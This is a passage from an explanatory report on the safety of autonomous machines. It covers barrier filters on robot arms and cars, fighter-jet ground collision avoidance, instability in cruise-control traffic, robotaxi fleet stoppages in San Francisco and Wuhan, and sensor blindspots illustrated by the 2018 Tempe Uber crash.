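| 120 m | 80 m | Acceleration of up to 5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Steady speed or slower |
| 60 m | 20 m | Braking of 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

The filter chooses the allowed command closest to the network's command. If the network's command would hold the car's speed steady at 60 metres, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the network is already braking harder than that, the filter changes nothing. A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter act later and more sharply. With $\alpha = 1$, the car may hold its speed at 60 metres, but must still brake fully at 40.

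The car can always obey this limit while $h$ is positive or zero, because the limit never requires more than full braking. Engineers can subtract another $0.5v$ from $h$ to allow for brakes that take half a second to engage. The margin then reaches zero at 50 metres.

### Automatic recovery on fighter jets

The longest practical record of an automatic backup comes from fighter aircraft, where it backs up a human pilot rather than the advanced controller. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted, or unconscious from a hard turn. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes cause 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

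Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the company's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which predicts collisions from the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres of height in such a pull, and another 125 metres for each second it spends rolling level first. As with the braking car, a backup that takes over with less room than this cannot prevent the crash.

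By the latest count, the ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since the US Air Force began using it in 2014. The figures come from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s. In one case, an F-16 student lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system began to recover the aircraft before the student came round.

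That is about one F-16 pilot a year. The count leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate. Still, saving an unconscious pilot from a dive is strong evidence that the backup works in the situation it was built for. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from ground collisions.

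The system's designers also had to avoid unnecessary activations, because a sudden pull-up in combat could be dangerous. Under a rule quoted by the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system should therefore activate only when required to prevent a ground collision. Pilots can override the system.

A fighter jet is an unusually favourable case for a backup controller because the ground is fixed and mapped, and the jet can normally escape by climbing into empty sky. A robot arm in a kitchen has to avoid moving cups and hands, and may have no obviously safe direction to move in.

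### Tests on vision-language-action models

Researchers have recently put barrier filters on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. All four studies described here used the π0.5 model and SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks with obstacles near the objects the robot has to handle or in the robot's path.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark along with a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to get in the way, and a detector finds it in the camera images. The software then draws one ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the obstacle and another around the gripper. The barrier function measures the gap between them. Correcting a command takes about a third of a millisecond, so the filter hardly slows the robot.

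Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole robot arm and anything it is holding. Their barrier function is like the height of a sheet pinned down at every obstacle surface and pushed up everywhere else. The software recalculates the function as obstacles move, using a fine grid near the task and a coarse one elsewhere. Each calculation takes about 9 milliseconds, compared with 262 milliseconds when the grid is fine everywhere.

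Two other studies focus on moving obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that protects the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the obstacle's movement in camera images. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reads the robot's intended target from the model's internal signals and treats everything else as an obstacle.

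| Test | Runs with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, all tasks | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, long tasks | 83.5% → 40.2% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, all tasks | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, varied target objects | 73.2% → 5.8% | 49.5% → 39.0% |
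| Agarwal, moving obstacles | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles, varied layouts | 84.5% → 29.0% | 86.5% → 66.5% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles, varied goals | 90.0% → 30.5% | 79.0% → 86.0% |

The studies count collisions differently, so the rows show the effect of each filter better than they rank the filters. Every filter prevented most collisions, but the effect on task success varied. A filter can help a robot finish its task by stopping the arm from knocking over a carton, which might hide the object it needs. It can also prevent the robot from finishing. In Hu's tests, the filter sometimes pushed the arm higher than it had been in most of the training demonstrations, and the model then behaved erratically. The safety filter itself started the kind of drift that behaviour cloning is prone to.

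The model also has no information about the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a robot that kept trying to pick up an object the filter blocked it from touching. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent.

Some of the successes lost to the filter had involved collisions. On the tasks with varied target objects, Wilkinson's filter reduced the share of tasks completed by about ten percentage points, but raised the share completed without a collision from 20.8 to 38.2 percent. More caution doesn't always lead to more safe successes, however. When Wilkinson and colleagues ran AEGIS under their own rules, it had three times as many collisions as their filter but completed about the same share of tasks safely.

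The evidence from physical robots is more limited. Agarwal ran 16 trials with the filter and 16 without it on a small physical robot arm. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 filtered trials and 11 unfiltered ones. It completed its task in 11 filtered trials and 13 unfiltered ones.

### What the guarantee depends on

Hu and colleagues prove that their gripper will never hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and enclosed it completely. With the filter running, their robot still had a collision in 31 percent of runs. The software sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged the obstacle's position or discarded part of its shape. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the arm, which sometimes hit things.

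A filter acts on the machine's estimate of the world, which can be wrong. Suppose the car's sensors place the lorry 12 metres too far away. When the car reaches the lorry, the filter still calculates that it has 12 metres left to brake, which is enough to stop from 11 metres per second (almost 25 miles an hour). The car can therefore hit the lorry at that speed while satisfying the barrier condition throughout.

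Estimates of an obstacle's position also go out of date. Park and colleagues tested a filter that located the obstacle perfectly at the start of each run but did not update the location afterward. On the tasks with varied goals and moving obstacles, 90.5 percent of runs had a collision, compared with 90.0 percent without a filter.

Better perception would not remove every collision. In one of Agarwal's tests, collisions occurred in 18 percent of runs even though the filter had the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The filter only approximates how the arm's links move, holds each command fixed until the next step, and doesn't cover the elbow or upper arm. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

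The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how the machine responds. If wet leaves reduce the car's braking from 5 to 3.5 metres per second every second, it needs 57 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Braking fully at 40 metres, the distance calculated from the filter's model, would again mean hitting the lorry at 11 metres per second. Engineers can allow for the worst case of both errors by assuming weak brakes and subtracting 12 metres from every measured distance. The car then has to begin full braking 69 metres away, so it must drive more slowly or leave larger gaps.

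Finally, the filter must always have a safe command available. The braking car has one as long as the lorry stays still, but a robot arm with a hand approaching from each side may not. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a fast enough obstacle can require the arm to move faster than its motors allow. When no safe command exists, Park's filter makes an emergency stop, which can itself cause harm in some places. Agarwal's filter carries out the model's original command, so it gives no protection in the most dangerous situations.

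Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards by whether they rely on machine learning. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can have a guard built from conventional navigation equipment, which engineers can verify thoroughly. A self-driving car's guard has to detect pedestrians, which currently requires machine learning. If the guard relies on the same perception system as the main software, neither will respond to a pedestrian that the system fails to detect.

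A simple emergency brake with its own sensor avoids this problem but covers fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at junctions. They suggest using layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where a limiting system keeps the plant within safe bounds and a separate system shuts it down if that fails. In a car, a learned safety system could handle most dangers smoothly, so the crude brake would rarely have to act.

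### Safe movements, harmful actions

Even a perfect barrier filter controls only the quantities that engineers write into it, such as distance, speed and force. Such a filter would let a robot hand a toddler a bottle of drain cleaner, as long as the robot moved slowly and gently and didn't bump into anything. It would also let a cleaning robot hide dirt under the rug.

Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A no-entry zone around people would protect the hand, but it would also stop a care robot from helping a patient out of bed. If engineers remove the zone for that task, some part of the system has to recognise when touching a person is appropriate, and Barez wants to keep that kind of judgement out of the safety layer.

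Some researchers are trying to build filters that take the meaning of rules and commands into account. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which language models translate safety rules into formal logic and monitor the robot about once a second, while a barrier filter handles fast movements. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about half a metre between the language model's checks. The survey also describes a lighter method that blocks commands that are dangerous in context, without waiting for a language model.

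*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a single filter trained to follow many rules expressed in words. The filter reduced collisions, but it worked less reliably from camera images than when given the obstacles' exact positions. With images, collision rates remained high on a grasping task and a wiping task. Such a filter can guard against dangers that a distance formula misses, but it is safe only if another AI model is right.

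## Instability across fleets and traffic

A safety filter checks the commands of one machine, so it can't prevent problems that arise from how machines interact. Traffic can stop even when every car keeps a safe distance from the one in front. Hundreds of robotaxis that each stop as a precaution can together delay a city's ambulances.

### Braking that grows along a line of cars

Suppose a lorry on a busy road slows by 2 miles an hour, and each car behind it slows by 10 percent more than the vehicle in front. The first car slows by 2.2 miles an hour and the second by 2.4. The twentieth slows by about 13.5, because $1.1^{20}$ is about 6.7, and the thirtieth by about 35. If the traffic was moving at 35 miles an hour, the thirtieth car stops, although nothing is blocking the road.

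Engineers call a line of vehicles *string stable* if speed changes shrink as they pass down the line, and *string unstable* if they grow. A line can be string unstable even if every vehicle in it is stable on its own, meaning that it eventually settles at the lead vehicle's speed.

The exaggeration comes partly from delay. Suppose the lorry suddenly slows by 2 metres per second and the car behind does the same one second later. The gap shrinks by 2 metres. If the car's cruise control keeps a fixed distance, the car must drive more slowly than the lorry for a while to regain those 2 metres. If it keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds instead, the correct distance at the new speed is 3 metres shorter, so the car doesn't need to slow below the lorry's speed.

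*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) reports road tests of adaptive cruise control, which follows the car ahead automatically, in seven car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles of driving. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings, so a longer gap alone didn't solve the problem. In a line of eight identical cars, a disturbance of 6 miles an hour grew by roughly 20 percent per car, to 25 miles an hour. The last car then fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, and its driver had to take over.

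*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) had already found this problem in an electric luxury sedan, and it quotes a 2003 study of three cars that predicted "substantial overshoots". These findings don't prove that adaptive cruise control makes traffic worse, because human drivers also exaggerate speed changes, possibly more than the cars do.

A car that changes speed less than the car ahead of it can calm the traffic behind. If one car passes on only half of each speed change, it cancels the growth from seven ordinary cars that each add 10 percent, since $1.1^7 \times 0.5$ is just under 1, so one car in eight would be enough. In an Arizona experiment published in 2018, about twenty people drove round a circular track until stop-and-go waves formed, and a single car under automated control largely smoothed them out. In November 2022, the CIRCLES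 research consortium took 100 specially equipped cars onto a freeway near Nashville. Results from open roads are harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun the same morning's traffic without the special cars, and other drivers can move into the gap that a smoothing car needs.

### The same software in thousands of cars

Cars that run the same software can also share a fault and fail together even when they don't interact, which is a form of common-cause failure. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo issued a recall in June after several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The recall covered nearly 4,000 cars because the rest might have failed in the same way.

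A similar problem came back five months later. California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall. Unlike one human driver misreading a closed lane, a fault in shared software can give regulators reason to take a whole fleet off the freeway, but a single update can also correct it in every car.

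### The San Francisco blackout

A fleet can halt even when its cars mostly do what their designers intended. According to Fortune, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first full account, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But it describes a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog, delayed the replies and added to the congestion.

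Two later filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, give more detail. One is from Waymo (2026). The other is the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also covers the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Traffic lights begin to fail, and Waymo's cars cope | Waymo |
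| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars to its depots because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and replies slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire; ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold | SFMTA |
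| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of incidents involving robotaxis peak | SFMTA |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company classed as needing outside help, and after over 96 percent of these the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion. The cars did fairly well at individual junctions, since even if all the stops had been at dark signals, about 5,400 of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long stop.

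The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many others because its staff had more urgent work. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two and a half hours on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive five times in three hours with the locations of stuck cars, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

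Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that some experts initially suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

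Waymo's later filing supports the first part of this diagnosis. The second part depends on when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems in the first hours of the outage, but firefighters had already moved one of them by mid-afternoon, and dispatchers began calling the hotline around 3 pm. By 5 pm at the latest, the company's own request data showed a clear warning, but it took another 55 minutes to suspend service.

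### How a queue gets out of control

Waymo has not disclosed its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't reconstruct the actual queue. Suppose, though, that 25 people each answer two requests a minute, or 50 in total. As long as fewer than 50 requests arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly. If 80 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front.

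The delay continues after the surge ends. If requests then drop to 40 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes an hour to clear. This may help explain why the reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service.

Waiting cars block other cars, which then add requests of their own. Suppose every 100 waiting requests lead to 5 extra ones a minute. After 20 minutes, the backlog is about 1,030 requests instead of 600. It grows faster as it gets larger, like the error of an unstable drone.

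The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that staff may need to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. For example, if five cars are stuck nose to tail at a junction, answering the front car could free all five, but the fifth can't move until the other four have. Staff who take requests strictly in order of arrival could spend much of their time on cars that are still blocked.

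Before Waymo gave an explanation, Smith also speculated that poor management of requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Waymo has since told the city that it created a triage-type system to prioritise operational issues.

### Stoppages in Wuhan and on the Fourth of July

At least two other large stoppages followed in 2026. On the evening of 31 March, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the Chinese technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Police said nobody was hurt, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) mentions videos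 showing that other vehicles had run into the back of some of the cars.

Police blamed a "system failure". A Chinese column, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, so they entered their minimal risk condition, which meant stopping where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

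If the column is right, more remote staff would not have helped these cars as they would have helped Waymo's in San Francisco, because these cars had lost their connection. They would have needed to reach a safe place by themselves. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, requires this kind of independence when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggest that the "safe stop" may not have allowed for the effect of a large-scale failure on traffic. Other drivers can usually get around one car stopped in a lane, but a hundred stopped on a city's main roads can block the vehicles sent to retrieve them.

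San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended new robotaxi permits in April and had lifted the suspension by late July. Apollo Go was back in three Wuhan districts by early August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

San Francisco had another stoppage on 4 July, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Waymo had updated its software after the blackout, but better handling of dark traffic lights doesn't keep cars from running out of charge. The two events had different triggers, but in each, many cars needed rescuing from the same streets at once.

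### Keeping a fleet moving

Spare staff are the most obvious remedy. In the queue example, 40 people could handle 80 requests a minute, but 15 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. The surge also grows with the fleet, so a company that adds cars needs more spare staff.

Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. Waymo can now tell its cars that an area has lost power, so they ask for confirmation less often. If this halved the requests in the example to 40 a minute, the original 25 people could cope. But Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and a car that asks less often will occasionally cross when a person would have told it to wait. Whether fewer requests are safer overall depends on how dangerous those crossings are compared with blocked junctions, and Waymo has not published enough data to tell.

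Waymo has also set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about failed traffic lights, which should let it act sooner. In the example, an alert set for a two-minute wait would go off after a little over three minutes, with only 100 requests in the queue. A company can also suspend service before trouble starts, as Waymo did in San Francisco days after the blackout because of a flood warning, according to a CNBC report summarised on Slashdot.

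Suspending service stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to reach a depot or parking space, possibly through the same dark junctions. On 20 December, some of Waymo's facilities also had no power. An early suspension therefore works best when the company has already chosen places where its cars can wait.

Staged updates limit the damage from faulty software. If a company with 4,000 cars sends an update to 40 of them first, and each drives 150 miles a day, they cover 42,000 miles in a week. A fault that appears once every 10,000 miles would probably show up about four times, while the other 3,960 cars were still running the old version. But 40 cars can't overload a queue, so to find that problem the company has to simulate the whole fleet and its staff, or hold a drill. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials.

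San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies and update as their fleets grow. California's new rules, adopted in April 2026, cover part of this. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes when officials close it off. A car boxed in by other stalled cars will not be able to leave. The state can now also limit the size of a fleet. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023, after cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, had blocked emergency vehicles, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent fleet cut with the company.

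Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised, and whether several did at the same time. However, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines immobilisation to cover only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. More than 96 percent of the long stops during the blackout would not have counted. The utilities commission collects data on all stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed reports, so the city's emergency planners can't see where its cars stopped or for how long.

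## How sensor blindspots arise

A sensor blindspot occurs when a fact that matters for safety never reaches the part of the software that chooses actions. Waymo's cars had a different problem in San Francisco, where they correctly detected the dark traffic lights but had trouble responding to them.

An autonomous system can miss something in its surroundings at three points. In a *sensing gap*, the sensors never register it because it is out of view, blocked by another object, or obscured by glare, fog or darkness. In a *processing loss*, the sensors register it but the software discards or mislabels it. In a *missed meaning*, the software identifies an object correctly but not what the object implies. For example, it may label a police officer as a pedestrian but not represent the officer's raised hand.

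Engineers can often use a recorded drive to tell whether a blindspot comes from a sensing gap, a processing loss or a missed meaning. If a person searching the raw sensor data can't find the fact the car missed, the cause is a sensing gap. If the fact is in the raw data but missing or wrong in the software's list of objects, the cause is a processing loss. If the list is accurate and the car still lacks information it needs, the cause is a missed meaning. An extra sensor can fill a sensing gap, but it won't fix a missed meaning, such as a failure to interpret a hand signal.

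### What each sensor fails to register

A camera measures the light that reaches it, so it needs a lit scene and clear air. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, note that cameras perform poorly in low light and, unlike human eyes, in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. Suppose a camera can record a brightness range of 4,000 to 1, and a sunlit road is 10,000 times brighter than a pedestrian in a tunnel entrance. No single exposure can capture both. Combining several exposures helps, but a low sun shining into the lens can still scatter light across the whole image.

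Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5 percent of its contrast. If visibility is 100 metres, the object keeps 22 percent at 50 metres.

Lidar does worse in the same fog, because its light has to travel out and back. Only about 5 percent of the light remains after the round trip to an object 50 metres away, and 0.25 percent at 100 metres. The droplets also reflect light back to the sensor, creating extra echoes.

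Lidar can miss dark surfaces even in clear air. The echo weakens with the square of the distance, so a lidar with a range of 200 metres for a white panel that reflects 80 percent of its light has a range of only 50 metres for black cloth that reflects 5 percent. Glass and wet surfaces may deflect the pulse away from the sensor. Feng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *From bits to atoms* (2026) that a chance reflection can cause the same perception failure as an attacker's laser.

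Radar works well in fog and dust because its waves, about 4 millimetres long in most car radars, are hundreds of times larger than a fog droplet. But long waves give a coarse picture. An antenna 10 centimetres wide produces a beam roughly 2 degrees wide, which spans 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres. That is wider than a traffic lane, so the radar may be unable to tell a car stopped in the lane from one parked beside it.

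Every sensor also has a limited field of view. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Uber crash in Tempe, describes radars that reached 180 metres in a 20-degree wedge but only 65 metres in a 90-degree one. At 70 metres, the narrow wedge extends 12 metres to either side, so a single radar would miss a cyclist approaching from 15 metres to the side.

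Satellite positioning can give a machine the wrong location. A receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites, and a timing error of 10 billionths of a second changes a measured distance by 3 metres. In a street of tall buildings, a signal may reach the receiver only after bouncing off a wall. If the detour adds 30 metres, that satellite appears 30 metres too far away, and the calculated position shifts. The Uber car used satellite positioning only to find its starting position, then located itself by matching lidar readings to a detailed map.

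### Why radar software ignores stationary objects

When a car travelling at 20 metres per second follows a lorry travelling at 18, it closes on the lorry at 2 metres per second. It closes on a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second, the same speed at which it approaches every road sign, drain cover and bridge ahead. Radar measures closing speed very well, so software can easily pick out the moving lorry. The stopped lorry looks much like the roadside clutter, especially if the radar can't tell which lane an object is in or whether it is above the road.

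Suppose a car passes 1,000 harmless stationary objects an hour and its software mistakes 1 in 100 of them for an obstacle. The car would brake hard ten times an hour, and another vehicle would soon hit it from behind. Designers of many driver-assistance systems therefore made the software ignore radar echoes from objects that the radar had never detected moving. The car then depends on its cameras to detect a stationary obstacle, such as a fire engine parked across the lane.

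The radar detected the fire engine, but the detection was lost in processing. A pedestrian crossing the vehicle's path at right angles may be lost in the same way, because walking sideways adds almost nothing to the closing speed. Radars with narrower beams reduce the problem because they can distinguish objects in the lane from objects on the verge.

### The Tempe crash of March 2018

The best-documented processing loss involved development software that Uber had substantially changed by the end of 2018. It is evidence about how such failures happen, but it provides little information about today's robotaxis.

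On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at 44 miles an hour with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. This is how NTSB reconstructed what followed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
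|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
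| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds, and software plans a gradual slowdown |

The software needed at least two positions to work out Herzberg's speed and direction. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and, with only one to work from, predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history of positions, the software predicted her path from that history and a typical goal for the object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane, so the software still did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

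The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. NTSB's explanation is that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car had enough time to stop. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but a limit on sudden changes meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Stopping this way from 44 miles an hour takes about 42 metres. The car was still roughly 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the software had just predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

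By the time the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop the car within its braking limits. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such cases because it was worried about hard braking for false alarms. During that second the operator could take over, but no alert sounded, and the car covered another 19 metres. Even after the delay, the software would brake fully only if that could prevent the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, but it would have hit her at about 20 if the brakes had reached the software's limit by the start of the delay.

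Police calculated that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear, according to Macrae. That takes less than half a second at a normal walking pace.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17, and the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

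According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and removed the delay. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version of the software, it identified a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran this test itself, and the newer version included other improvements, but the result supports the conclusion that the sensors had collected enough information.

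According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so the replay doesn't show that the software was the only cause.

### A correct label without the meaning

When a roadworker holds up a stop sign with one hand and waves traffic through with the other, a car's software may correctly identify the person and the sign but still leave the car waiting indefinitely. For the car to proceed, the software needs to represent the gesture, the worker's authority over traffic, and the fact that the gesture overrides the sign.

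The meanings a system misses often depend on how objects relate to each other. A ball rolling out between parked cars is harmless in itself, but a child may follow it. A kitchen robot may accurately locate a pan of hot oil and a toddler but lack software to flag that the toddler can reach the pan's handle.

Training data partly explains these failures. If image labelers mark everyone on foot as "pedestrian", the network isn't trained to distinguish a traffic officer's signal from a wave to a friend. Labeling gestures would help with gestures, but developers can't list every combination of objects in advance. Large vision-language models, such as the one Waymo uses for unusual scenes, have learned many such connections from text and pictures, but their answers may still be wrong.

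### Why a network can be confident about something new

Perception software usually assigns a confidence score to each label. Because of how many networks calculate this score, it is often not low even when the object is unfamiliar.

Suppose a network has three labels, and gives each object a score for each. It converts the scores $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}.$$

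| Object | Vehicle score | Pedestrian score | Bicycle score | Reported probability of "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 8 | 5 | 4 | 94% |
| Shipping container lying on the road | 2 | −1 | −2 | 94% |

The container matches every label much worse than the car does, but the formula that converts scores to probabilities uses only the differences between scores. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so the network assigns 94 percent to the best of three bad matches. The planner may then predict that the container will drive away.

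Confidence can even rise as objects become less like the training data. Suppose the network has learned to associate large flat metal panels with vehicles, and the container has far more flat metal than any car. If this doubles the differences between the scores, the reported probability rises to 99.7 percent. In many networks, confidence depends on how far an object lies from the boundary between two labels, and an object can be far from that boundary while also being far from anything in the training data.

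Molloy and McDermid warn that learned models are often overconfident about inputs that are rare in their training data. They distinguish uncertainty about how well a model fits its data from uncertainty due to poor input, such as a foggy image, and from the risk of using the model in situations it wasn't designed for. A figure of 94 percent may be accurate on average over ordinary traffic, and a test on such traffic would confirm it but provide little evidence about containers.

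Adding a fourth label, "something else", helps only if the network learns in training when to use it. Uber's software had such a label, "other", but its rules treated any object with that label as stationary, and as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

### Why no alarm sounds

A broken camera is usually easy to detect because it sends no image or a frozen one, but a working camera pointed at fog sends a valid image of fog. In the notation of the control loop, an observation is $y = h(x)$. If an empty road and a road with a stopped lorry produce the same $y$, the planner will choose the same action for both, and any alarm that depends only on $y$ will also respond identically.

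Molloy and McDermid argue that the planner has to treat the system's picture of the world as true because it has nothing to check it against. Correct decision-making can therefore produce dangerous behaviour when that picture is wrong. On the night of the Tempe crash, Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures.

An alarm needs information from a further source, such as a second kind of sensor, a map, or a memory of what was there a moment ago. Software can also look for signs of poor visibility, such as faded lane markings. This can warn that the camera would miss a lorry, but it won't reveal whether one is there. The warning also depends on additional perception software, which can itself fail.

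### The investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, fails to warn drivers when its cameras' view has deteriorated. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to supervise it. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

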